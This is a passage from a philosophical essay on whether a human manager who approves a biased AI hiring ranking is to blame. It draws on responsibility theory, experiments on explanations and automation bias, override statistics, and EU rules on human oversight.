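Herbert and the system disagree in 300 cases, and the system is right in 225 of them. If Herbert always defers to the system, he makes 100 errors. If he always overrides it when they disagree, he makes 250, and if he tosses a coin in those cases, he can expect to make 175.

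Deferring is therefore not arbitrary if Herbert knows these figures, because they give him a good reason to follow the system even when he has no idea why it ranked someone low. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a known track record reduces the problem, but they point out that the two records may be equally good and that it can be hard to tell whether anyone has picked the best applicant. Herbert's company will seldom learn how the people it rejected would have done, so it may never be able to fill in a table like this one.

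Even with the table, Herbert needs some way of telling when to override the system. If he always defers, he makes the same 100 errors as the system would make without him. He can improve on that only in the 75 cases where he is right and the system is wrong. If he could pick out all of them, only 25 errors would remain, but he would have to tell them apart from the 225 cases where he is wrong and the system is right. An unreliable clue could lead him to make more errors than the system. If he used it to override the system in 30 of the 75 cases but also in 45 of the 225, he would make 115 errors.

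The dilemma is too strict in other ways, though. When Herbert and the system agree, they are right in 675 of 700 cases, or about 96%, compared with 90% for the system alone. Since the verdicts they agree on are more reliable, the company could settle those cases quickly and spend its time on the 300 disputed ones. Herbert also doesn't have to choose between the two verdicts straight away. He could interview April, call her last employer or ask a colleague who hasn't seen the ranking. Baum and colleagues say that in many cases of disagreement Herbert can bear direct responsibility if and only if he has a suitable explanation of the recommendation. But new evidence about April might resolve the disagreement equally well.

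A good overall record can also hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applicants are Black women, and the system misjudges 30 of them and 70 of the other 950. It is right in 900 cases, but it is more likely to be wrong than right about a Black woman such as April. If Herbert judges Black women as accurately as he judges everyone else, he should trust his own judgement about her. To know this, he needs the system's error rates for different groups, which an explanation of April's rank would not give him.

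There is some evidence that recruiters' own judgement can be valuable. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared manual searches, automated matching and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. The human recruiters produced candidate lists that were fairer on gender than the purely automated ones, and more deliberation made the outcomes fairer. The study covers only gender on one platform, and it does not show that recruiters can recognise a biased recommendation. It does suggest Herbert should read the applications before he looks at the ranking. However, if he shares the system's prejudice, his judgement of April will match its ranking, and nothing will alert him to the error.

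### Knowingly accepting a risk

In the case of disagreement, Herbert knows that systems of this kind may have hidden bugs or biases. So it might seem that he chose to risk discriminating and can't plead ignorance when it happens.

But Herbert can know that some rankings are biased without knowing that this one is. Every way of choosing managers carries some risk of discrimination, including Herbert's own reading of the applications. If knowing about the risk were enough for blame, everyone who hires people would be to blame for every hidden bias. Whether Herbert is to blame depends on whether he should have taken the risk, as it does for the driver who has epilepsy.

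The objection does reveal a difficulty in Baum and colleagues' argument. They think an explanation that mentions proxies can help make Herbert responsible, even though he may still only suspect discrimination. If suspicion can be enough, we have to ask how strong it must be. Knowing that hiring software sometimes discriminates already gives Herbert a weak reason for suspicion. A newspaper report about the product he uses would give him a stronger one, and the suspicious postcode is stronger still, because it concerns April and gives him something to check. The explanation therefore doesn't mark a sharp boundary between when Herbert can and can't be blamed, and he deserves more blame for going ahead the more warning he had.

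### Ignorance that is Herbert's own fault

Philosophers disagree about how much awareness blame requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* asks whether a blameworthy person must be aware that her conduct is wrong all things considered, or whether it is enough that she believes it has the features that make it wrong, or could become aware of them. On the most demanding view, Herbert might escape direct blame even if he saw that race had lowered April's rank, as long as he didn't think his conduct was wrong. His blame can depend on what he could have noticed under the least demanding view.

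Herbert might have been able to notice a lot without any explanation. Suppose he could have re-entered April's application with a different postcode and seen her rise six places. If the test took ten minutes, the accreditation probably wouldn't excuse him for not trying it, particularly if he had put her in his top three and was puzzled by her rank. A single test like this could miss a bias that depends on a combination of inputs, so he would have a better excuse if he had tried it and found nothing than if he had never looked.

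His ignorance might also result from an earlier fault, such as deleting the vendor's warning unread. Philosophers call following responsibility back to such a fault "tracing". Manuel Vargas argued that many apparent examples of tracing fail because the person did not meet the epistemic condition at the earlier time either. Suppose that, years before his company bought any software, Herbert skipped a statistics seminar that would have taught him to recognise proxies. He had no reason to think that anyone would lose a post because he missed it.

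Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, outlines two strategies for answering Vargas and argues that further attention to the epistemic condition makes tracing much less problematic. Herbert's responsibility depends a good deal on how precisely he must have foreseen the harm. He could not have foreseen what would happen to April in particular. But if he skipped a training session on bias in the system he was about to use, he could have foreseen that he might overlook a biased ranking, and that seems precise enough. The accreditation protects him only if he otherwise took the care one could reasonably expect of a personnel manager.

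### Laboratory tests and human experts

A doctor who prescribes a drug after a blood test may not know how the laboratory's analyser works, but nobody thinks her choice of drug is arbitrary. Managers likewise rely on lawyers and accountants whose reasoning they couldn't reconstruct. If these people can be responsible for their decisions, it is not obvious why Herbert should need an explanation to be responsible for his.

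The doctor's tests, however, usually measure one quantity, such as the level of potassium in the blood. She knows what that level means, weighs it against the patient's symptoms and can repeat the test if the result looks odd. April's rank is instead a verdict on the question Herbert has to decide. A human expert could also give him a verdict, but he could ask her for her reasons. Baum and colleagues think software should provide reasons as human experts would. If an accountant told Herbert not to appoint April but could not say why, he ought to hesitate.

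The comparison also supports part of their conclusion. If the laboratory mixes up two samples and the drug harms the patient, the doctor is responsible for prescribing it, but she has an excuse for the harm. They say much the same about Herbert. Relying on an unexplained source can be reasonable, and people who do so are not to blame for errors they could not have detected.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that an algorithm's "justifiability" matters more than the openness of its inner workings. By this they mean its ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. The blood test fits this idea well, since the doctor can understand why a result calls for a certain treatment without understanding the analyser. Herbert could likewise decide well if he had the facts about April and the post that count for or against appointing her.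 But he could have a sound justification and still not know about the bias. If another applicant really was better, someone could justify rejecting April even though her race and sex had lowered her rank.

### Explanations in the form of reasons

Baum and colleagues therefore want the software to reveal the considerations that produced its recommendation. They distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against something, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on, whether or not they are true. If a woman eats spinach because she wrongly believes it is a good source of iron, that belief gives her a motivating reason but not a normative one. In the deliberately thin sense they apply to software, a system's motivating reasons are the information that plays a certain role in determining its output, and the system need not be aware of anything.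 If the system showed Herbert only good reasons for its ranking, he would never see its mistakes.

A list of facts is not enough either, because the same fact can count differently for Herbert than it does in the system's ranking. Suppose Herbert knows that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and the system's data includes the bribe. In the system, the bribe cancels the advantage of a Yale degree and counts against April as a sign of poor moral integrity. Herbert, who is unscrupulous in this version, also thinks the degree no longer counts for much, but he likes the idea of a manager from a rich, well-connected family. To see where his assessment differs from the system's, he needs to know what role the bribe played in the ranking and how much weight it had.

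Many existing tools give "counterfactual" explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. For example, an explanation might be that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale. Herbert could not tell from this whether the bribe counted against April, merely cancelled the value of her degree, or both. He accepts only one of these two roles, so he would have to investigate further to find where he and the system disagree.

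A reason explanation is harder to produce, because the weights of a neural network may contain nothing that corresponds to a reason a person could understand. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that gives much the same recommendations for applications similar to April's, and taking the reasons from that model. A method called LIME already explains individual predictions with simpler local models. But two models can give the same recommendation for different reasons, so Herbert satisfies the epistemic condition only if the explanation reveals what lowered April's rank in the system he actually used.

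Misleading explanations are a real danger in hiring. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) discusses an internal Amazon program that learned from ten years of applications, mostly from men, and downgraded CVs containing the word "women's". It argues that standard explanation methods would have attributed the rejections to apparently neutral features, such as technical skills and university rankings, and hidden the role of gender. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation can make a hiring recommendation look reasonable even if it misdescribes the computation behind the recommendation. It proposes a tool, still speculative, that would let recruiters and auditors test which internal features affect a recommendation.

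A false explanation could make it harder for Herbert to discover the discrimination than no explanation would. If he read on the screen that April lacked technical skills, he would have a specific reason to trust the ranking and less reason to investigate it, and he would probably also have a better excuse for missing the discrimination.

### Experiments on explanations

Even a faithful explanation helps people only if they use it to tell good recommendations from bad ones. In the constructed example, Herbert had to find the 75 cases where he was right without overriding the system in too many of the other 225. If he had been overriding the system too often, explanations that merely made him more willing to follow it would reduce his errors, but they would not help him find those 75 cases.

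Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made the participants' decisions more accurate, but apparently by making people more willing to follow the advice whether or not it was correct. That improves accuracy when the advice is usually right, but it does not help anyone find the errors.

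The system in this experiment analysed a car's photographs and technical specifications separately, then combined the results. Participants followed the advice more often when they saw that the two analyses agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. Seeing that the analyses disagreed did not change their decisions. If Herbert's screen showed that April's work history and test results both pointed to a low rank, he might find this convincing even if the same bias had affected both.

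Earlier research gives little reason to expect more. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Another analysis found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations did not improve it further. However, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports research in which causal explanations helped participants recognise when a system was unreliable, and people were more likely to question a system whose visual and textual explanations conflicted.

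The effect of an explanation may depend on its content. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how these supported the system's verdict or its degree of certainty. Participants who saw them relied on wrong advice no more than those who saw no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that participants found the explanations more helpful than having none, and said they used them more often when the system was correct (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%). Such explanations may therefore avoid the harm that persuasive summaries have done in other studies. But April would need Herbert's explanations to make her rely less on wrong advice, and the explanations in this experiment did not have that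 effect.

Experience with AI also seems to make a difference. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people gave up their own answer for the system's. Among participants who read text explanations, those without previous experience of AI switched 76.7% of the time when this corrected a mistake, and almost as often, 73.3%, when the system was wrong. Those with experience switched 51.1% and 36.9% of the time, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, but they also rejected more good advice. Participants reported their own experience, and something else about them might explain the difference. Still, the result fits the view that Herbert needs background knowledge to make use of an explanation.

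*Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) compared an ordinary recruiting dashboard with versions that added one of three kinds of explanation, in an experiment with 410 personnel managers based in Germany. How helpful, trustworthy and accessible the managers found the explanations depended partly on how much they knew about AI. A company that asks its managers what they think of the explanations should therefore also test whether they can spot a biased ranking.

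These results do not refute the philosophical argument. The epistemic condition requires only that Herbert be in a position to know, and he could be in that position even if most managers would overlook the clue. But if nearly every conscientious manager would overlook it, blaming Herbert for doing so looks unfair. An explanation changes what he is responsible for only if a competent person in his job could be expected to understand it.

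### Reasons that the reviewer cannot contest

A company might name Herbert as the responsible person without giving him a usable explanation. Elden (2026) discusses this problem, in which people are assigned responsibility for decisions whose reasons they cannot contest. To contest the reasons for April's rank, Herbert would have to know them and be able to compare them with the facts about her. If he has only the rank, he cannot say what is wrong with it, even if he disagrees with it.

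The company can still give him duties, and a contract might make him liable for errors, but neither makes him blameworthy for discrimination he was not in a position to recognise. He does have to answer for what he could have done, such as reading April's file, recording his own assessment before he saw the ranking and reporting the disagreement to someone who could investigate. If he skipped these steps, she can blame him for that, and possibly for the rejection too if they would have revealed the bias.

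Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. For the category that includes recruitment software, it takes effect on 2 December 2027. The stated aim of the oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a reviewer could serve that aim without being to blame for the errors that get through. If Herbert checks what he can and passes his doubts to an auditor who can see the system's error rates, the company may catch the bias against April even though Herbert could not have identified it himself.

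## Whether the reviewer has enough control to be responsible

Suppose Herbert's company now shows him that April's college and postcode lowered her rank, and has trained him to see what that probably means. He approves the rejection anyway. Whether April can blame him still depends on the control condition, because a person can know that something is going wrong and be unable to do anything about it.

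The reviewer controlled whether he signed, since nobody physically forced him to press the button. Whether he controlled what happened to April depends on what would have happened if he had refused. He probably has very little control over how the system treats the next Black woman who applies.

### Approving by habit

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, a person has guidance control over an action if the process that led to it was her own and "moderately responsive" to reasons. A process becomes someone's own when she takes responsibility for it. Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, explains this as seeing oneself as the agent of the behaviour that processes of that kind produce. Herbert very likely sees himself this way even when he acts without thinking, such as when he changes gear or clicks "approve".

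A process is responsive to reasons if it is both receptive, meaning that it enables the person to recognise reasons, and reactive, meaning that it leads the person to act on them. Fischer and Ravizza demand more receptivity than reactivity. The person must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and some of the reasons must be moral. A manager who saw ten years' experience as a reason to appoint someone, but not twelve years', would fail this test. For reactivity, Fischer and Ravizza require only that the process would lead the person to act on a sufficient reason in some possible situation, because they think a process that can react to one such reason can react to any.

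Now suppose Herbert has confirmed a list of 40 recommendations every morning for a year and has never found anything wrong. April's name comes up and he clicks to confirm. Would he have refused if there had been a good reason to?

Fischer and Ravizza hold fixed the process that actually produced the action, and reading a file is a different process from clicking through a list. Herbert is a good judge of managers, but even if he would have responded to the reasons in the applicant's file had he read it, that doesn't show he had guidance control. His control depends on how he would have responded to a good reason while he was clicking. Suppose the top of the screen had shown that the system had rejected every Black applicant that week. An experienced driver can think about dinner and still brake when a child runs into the road. Herbert had guidance control if he would have stopped in the same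 way, and lacked it if he would have gone on clicking.

Herbert would surely have stopped if the list had included the chief executive's daughter. That may satisfy the reactivity condition, but someone who notices only the names of powerful people does not recognise reasons in the right pattern. Critics have pointed out that a person's decision process can be receptive to reasons in general and still miss the particular reason that mattered. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, such a person still seems to be in control. Herbert may be in this position when the bias is well hidden, and his excuse is then that he could not have known about it.

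If Herbert's habit was unresponsive, April can still ask how he acquired it. He is indirectly responsible if he stopped reading files out of boredom and could foresee that he would miss things. If the company gives him 20 minutes for the whole list, he has 30 seconds for each applicant, and the person who set that pace is more responsible than he is.

Herbert can control the process behind April's rejection even though it runs through the vendor's software, which does not belong to him. A sailor who steers by a compass still controls her boat, because she trusts the compass for her own reasons and stops trusting it when it points at the wrong headland. Herbert's deference to the ranking is likewise his own, provided that a complaint or a run of odd results would make him suspend it.

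### Only one option

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Harry Frankfurt (1969) uses a story about Black and Jones to argue that "I had no choice" is not a complete excuse. He begins with simpler cases, in which Jones decides to do something for his own reasons and is then threatened with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, Jones is too stubborn for the threat to affect him. In another, he panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone. In a third, he would have given in to the threat, but he acts on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt excuses only the man who panics. The third man would also have had to give in, but he didn't act because of the threat.

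The example of Black avoids the objection that the third man was still free to defy the threat and take the penalty, because Black would not let Jones decide otherwise. Frankfurt added in a footnote that a machine could play Black's part. For example, software could monitor Herbert's cursor and record a rejection even if he moves towards "keep". Suppose Herbert dislikes working with Black women and happily clicks "reject". He is just as much to blame as he would have been with ordinary software, because the override played no part in what he did.

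Frankfurt therefore proposed that a person is not responsible if he acted *only* because he could not have done otherwise. He included "only" because people sometimes want to do what they have to do. Suppose Herbert thinks April belongs on the shortlist, but the form comes back to him every time he clicks "keep", until he gives up and clicks "reject". He acted only because he had no alternative, so he has an excuse. If he was glad of the restriction, he may have no excuse. Frankfurt admitted that it can be very hard to tell which motive a person acted on. An assessment that Herbert wrote down before seeing the ranking would be useful evidence.

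The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) finds little consensus on whether Frankfurt was right, and describes the opposing argument that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid. That argument has some force when Herbert is trying to keep April, but much less when he is glad to be rid of her.

People who say they had "no choice" at work usually mean that the alternative would have had bad consequences for them. The encyclopedia discusses a man who hands his wallet to a robber demanding his money or his life. In one sense he could have refused, because he controlled his arm, but in another sense no reasonable person could have. How much Herbert is to blame depends partly on how much pressure he is under. If he only has to write half a page of justification to override the system, he is under less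 pressure than the man being robbed and still has a real option, though it is a nuisance. If he would lose his job, he has a better excuse, though perhaps not a complete one.

### When no option would help

A person may be responsible for an action but not for its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the principle that someone is responsible for a consequence only if she could have prevented it. Suppose Jones votes Republican by choice, but Black would have made him do so otherwise. Jones may be responsible for his vote, but not for the fact that the Republican has one more vote. On this principle, if Herbert rejects April out of prejudice but his clicks have no effect on the software, he is to blame for rejecting her, but not for her failure to get the post.

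In an example from William Rowe, a woman throws a switch that sends a train onto a track where someone has tied up a dog. Unknown to her, a man was ready to throw the switch if she did not. Rowe thinks she is responsible for the dog's death, although she could not have prevented it. Whether or not Rowe is right, April has a grievance against the prejudiced Herbert, because he treated her with contempt.

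A reviewer usually fails by omission, letting someone else's error through. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Bob sees a man being robbed and decides not to bother calling the police, unaware that every telephone in the city is out of order. He seems not to be responsible for failing to call them, since he couldn't have, though he may be responsible for failing to try. Fischer and Ravizza once concluded that responsibility for an omission, unlike responsibility for an action, requires the ability to do otherwise, but they later withdrew this claim.

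Herbert is like Bob if the "keep" button on Herbert's screen isn't connected to anything. If Herbert never presses it, he is probably not to blame for failing to keep April, but she can blame him for not trying. If he had tried even once, he might have found that the button did nothing.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to let a person influence a system. Their examples are broken stop buttons and workplaces where everyone ignores what the person does. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, draw on this work to argue that oversight based on pseudo-choices is neither effective nor morally responsible. They warn that designers may be tempted to leave such choices on screen so that the user still appears to be deciding.

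A second option is not enough to make a choice genuine. Suppose Herbert can click "reject" or "reject and invite to apply again". Neither option gives April a fair hearing. Michael McKenna has proposed that an alternative matters to responsibility only if it was in the person's control, was morally less bad, and was something the person could reasonably have considered. Inviting April to apply again is slightly kinder than simply rejecting her, but it is just as discriminatory.

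Herbert's excuse in a pseudo-choice therefore depends on two claims, that nothing he could have done would have prevented the harm and that he went along with it only for that reason. The first is harder to establish than it looks, because he had options beyond those on the screen. He could have telephoned the head of recruitment, refused to sign, or told April that she had grounds for a complaint. If one of these had a decent chance of preventing the harm and required little sacrifice from him, he cannot plead that the software gave him no choice.

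### Meaningful human control

So far the question has been whether Herbert controls his own decision. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked whether people control the whole system he is part of. They were trying to define "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons that many people supported without agreeing on what it required. They adapted Fischer and Ravizza's theory, applying it to a system of people, machines and institutions rather than to the process inside one person.

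Their account has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can legitimately hold her responsible for them.

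A signature is neither necessary nor sufficient for tracking. Herbert's company fails the tracking condition in April's case because its decision varied with her postcode, although it wants the most suitable manager and has every reason not to discriminate. It would still fail if Herbert signed every page. An automatic brake can track its designers' reasons very well in the half second when no driver could intervene.

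The tracing condition can fail in a company full of competent people. Herbert knows that April may hold him responsible but doesn't understand the system. The vendor's engineer understands the system but thinks that hiring decisions are the customer's business. The condition fails here because it requires one person both to understand the system and to recognize that others may hold them responsible.

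This account is more useful for designing an organisation than for blaming anyone in it, because a system may fail to track the right reasons through an error that even a careful person could not have found. It also needs an independent view of which reasons are relevant, since software could perfectly track the wishes of a company that wanted to exclude Black women.

### What an effective reviewer needs

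Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs *causal power* to change the system or its effects, and *epistemic access*, or sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help. She also needs *self-control*, the ability to decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out, and *fitting intentions*, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

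Each condition can fail while the other three hold. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars may have a working stop button and good information, but be too bored to keep her mind on the job. A racist who oversees university admissions may be alert, well informed and powerful, but use his position to lower the rankings of applicants of colour.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with fitting intentions. Frankfurt's story is a counterexample to this equation. Jones can decide only on what Black wants, so he lacks self-control as Sterz and colleagues define it, yet he seems responsible for what he does. They cite Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control in support of their definition, but guidance control does not require alternatives. Alternatives are essential for oversight, though,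 so a company can have a reviewer it can rightly blame but who cannot prevent anything. For example, if Herbert's software would have overruled any other decision, he could be to blame for rejecting April, but he was useless as a safeguard.

Herbert's intentions may also conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who is supposed to correct unfairness and also to invite only the best candidates. If he can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable, one part of his job works against the other. A duty to explain himself may make him more attentive, but if he has to file a report whenever he overrides the system and can't think of a good explanation, he may let the ranking stand.

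Later work adds conditions that do not depend on the overseer alone. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight makes harm less likely and less severe, and achieving this depends partly on whether the system's errors are detectable and whether the available interventions work. The paper also takes into account the risks that human intervention introduces. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds principles from work design research to the four conditions, and suggests that a satisfying job could make fitting intentions more likely. If Herbert's job is reduced to confirming 40 lines a morning, the company should foresee that he may stop caring.

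### Automation bias

People who work with a reliable system tend to stop checking it. Psychologists call this automation bias and define it as using an automated aid's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It can lead to errors of omission, where someone does nothing because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, where someone follows bad advice despite having evidence against it.

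The bias is partly a sensible response to experience. If a system is usually right, checking it rarely turns up a mistake, and a busy person has reason to attend to something else. When nothing bad happens for a while, she may check even less, which some psychologists call "learned carelessness". She also gets less practice at noticing mistakes when the system makes fewer of them.

The effect can be large even among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

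Telling people about the bias does not eliminate it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites earlier research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation has worked better in some studies, though people like such systems less.

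A reviewer's lapse is easier to forgive when it comes from a tendency that nearly everyone shares. But the tendency excuses him less if he knows about it and could easily guard against it. If Herbert has time to write down his own shortlist first and doesn't bother, April can fairly complain about him. But if the software shows him the ranking before he can open any files, she would do better to complain about whoever designed the screen.

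### How often reviewers override the system

Not all reviewers defer to the system. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed existing studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the safety alerts they saw when prescribing drugs. In the studies Green surveyed, American judges also often went against risk scores, typically by detaining defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. In several places, they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London, however, overestimated a live facial recognition system, judging its matches correct at three times the actual rate.

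These results are old and the tools have changed, but they show that deference depends heavily on the setting. A doctor who sees dozens of irrelevant warnings a day learns to dismiss them. A judge may worry more about releasing someone who then commits a crime than about detaining someone who would not have committed one. In a 2026 experiment by Faas and colleagues, people supervising a simulated drone rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions, but rejecting them could not have saved the drone.

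Some regulators treat a very low override rate as a sign that a process is really automated. This suspicion is reasonable, but the rate needs careful interpretation. Suppose a system recommends one of two options in each of 1,000 cases and is wrong in 30 of them. Two reviewers each override 30 recommendations, a rate of 3%.

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Errors after review |
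|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 27 | 3 | 6 |
| Careless reviewer | 1 | 29 | 58 |

The careful and careless reviewers override equally often, but the careful one removes most of the errors, while the careless one, who does about as well as someone choosing at random, nearly doubles them. If a company set its managers a quota of overrides, they could meet it and the company could still end up with worse decisions.

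A low refusal rate also fits a reviewer who reads every file, forms his own opinion and finds that a good system's recommendations nearly always match it. His record doesn't show that he would have accepted a recommendation he had good reason to refuse. Guidance control concerns what he would have done with a bad recommendation, and he may have seen very few.

The override rate is more informative when someone knows independently how often the system is wrong. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, the system misjudged 30 of the 50 Black women. If Herbert overrode only two of its recommendations about them, he let at least 28 errors through. The company could also test him by adding fictitious applications with recommendations it knows to be wrong. If he catches most of them, his low override rate in ordinary work is nothing to worry about.

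### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

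According to European data protection authorities, a decision can still be based "solely" on automated processing under Article 22 even if a person approves it. As Green reports, their guidance requires the human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the British regulator says that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because someone has "rubber-stamped" it. On this reading, a company could not take April's rejection outside Article 22 by having Herbert spend two seconds approving it.

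The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, for details of her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. By the same reasoning, if Herbert's company were in the EU and nearly always followed the ranking, April's low rank could itself count as a decision, and the vendor could not defend itself just by pointing out that Herbert had signed off.

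The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to do so effectively. According to Sterz and colleagues, who used the text Parliament approved in March 2024, Article 14 says the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and halt the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give them the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for recruitment software and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

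Most of these duties fall on the vendor and on Herbert's employer. That seems right, since they decide how much time he has and whether anyone listens when he objects. But the Act leaves a lot open. Sterz and colleagues criticise Article 14 as a loose collection of items, some as specific as a stop button and others as vague as a proper understanding of the system. Article 14 mentions only one of many psychological biases, and it omits understanding the system's inputs, although an odd input might alert Herbert to a problem. The measures apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so courts will have to decide how much of this a personnel manager needs.

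### Green's objection

Green thinks such rules can make things worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them relied on people being able to correct an algorithm's mistakes, but he argues that the evidence does not support this. People accept bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations often increase their trust without improving their judgement.

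If Green is right, a human reviewer is worse than a safeguard that merely fails, because governments use the reviewer's presence to justify buying software they would otherwise have to reject. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted the accuracy and fairness of a risk score called COMPAS, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It then upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent, because scores that never change a sentence are pointless, and if they do change sentences, the court should have asked whether they were good enough to.

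He concludes that policymakers who trust an algorithm only when people often override it should improve it or stop using it. He also thinks these rules shift responsibility from the officials who chose the software to the employees who operate it.

Sterz and colleagues reply that this is no reason to give up on human oversight. They cite cases where people did catch a system's errors, including one Green himself mentions, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many mistaken risk scores. They argue that nobody can sensibly judge whether oversight works before specifying what makes it effective. This is fair but answers only part of the objection, because a clear list of conditions does not show that an ordinary office can meet them. Vendors could also cite the list in their marketing as easily as they now cite the human in the loop.

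A better reply is that some errors are much easier to catch than others. Green says that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one oneself. This is plausible when Herbert has to decide whether April will be a successful manager in five years' time, but not when the system has recorded her eight years' experience as eight months, because he can see that mistake by opening her CV. Whether a tool is useful or dangerous therefore depends on how easily people can recognise and correct its mistakes, as well as on how often it makes them. A lone reviewer gives least protection against errors that are hard to recognise, such as a biased ranking that looks like an ordinary judgement of merit.

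Green does not want to remove people from these decisions either. He proposes that before a public agency uses an algorithm, it should justify in writing why it needs the algorithm and give evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public should review and approve this case. He accepts that better training and design may improve oversight. His disagreement with Sterz and colleagues is over who must show that the algorithm is needed and that oversight works, and when.

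He has the stronger case on that point. Before relying on Herbert, his company could find out whether he catches biased rankings in the time it gives him, even though it is not a public agency and doesn't need voters' permission. If it never checks, and Herbert misses the bias against April after reviewing her file conscientiously, the executive who set up the process had more control over that failure than Herbert did.

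## Accepting responsibility, feeling responsible and being blamed

Suppose Herbert's company adds a clause to his contract in which he accepts full responsibility for every rejection he approves. When the bias comes to light, he feels dreadful about April, and a local newspaper names him as the man who turned her away. He has now accepted responsibility, he feels responsible, and other people blame him. All three could be true of a manager who did nothing wrong, and none of them has to be true of a prejudiced manager.

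### Accepting blame in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) proposed that a person can become responsible for a machine's actions by agreeing to be. They were replying to Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons. In one of his cases, a robot attacks a platoon that is clearly surrendering. Champagne and Tonkens agree that it would be unfair to blame the programmer and pointless to blame a machine that cannot suffer. But a president or general could agree, as a condition of holding office, to accept blame and punishment for whatever such robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility because the person who accepts it is identified in advance, but its extent is not.

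Champagne and Tonkens think the commander who signs needs no causal connection to the killing apart from her agreement. People create some relations simply by agreeing on them, as when they let the word "chair" stand for chairs. Scapegoating also ties a person to a harm she didn't cause, but a scapegoat hasn't consented. Champagne and Tonkens compare the commander to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' conduct as part of the job, and to a patient who takes on some responsibility by giving informed consent. In exchange for accepting responsibility, the commander gets the prestige of the office, and perhaps praise for anything the robots do well.

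The arrangement would have practical advantages. A commander who expects punishment has a strong reason to check the robots before she deploys them, and if nobody is willing to sign, the army should not use them. Champagne and Tonkens claim only that Sparrow overlooked a way of having someone to hold responsible, and they do not endorse such weapons.

However, a person can't make herself blameworthy by announcing that she is. Suppose a teacher finds a broken window, and a pupil who was at home all day offers to take the blame. The teacher could accept her money for the glass, but he would be mistaken to resent her for breaking it. Similarly, the commander is at fault if she deployed the robots carelessly, whether or not she signed anything. But if she took every reasonable precaution, her signature doesn't make the massacre her wrongdoing.

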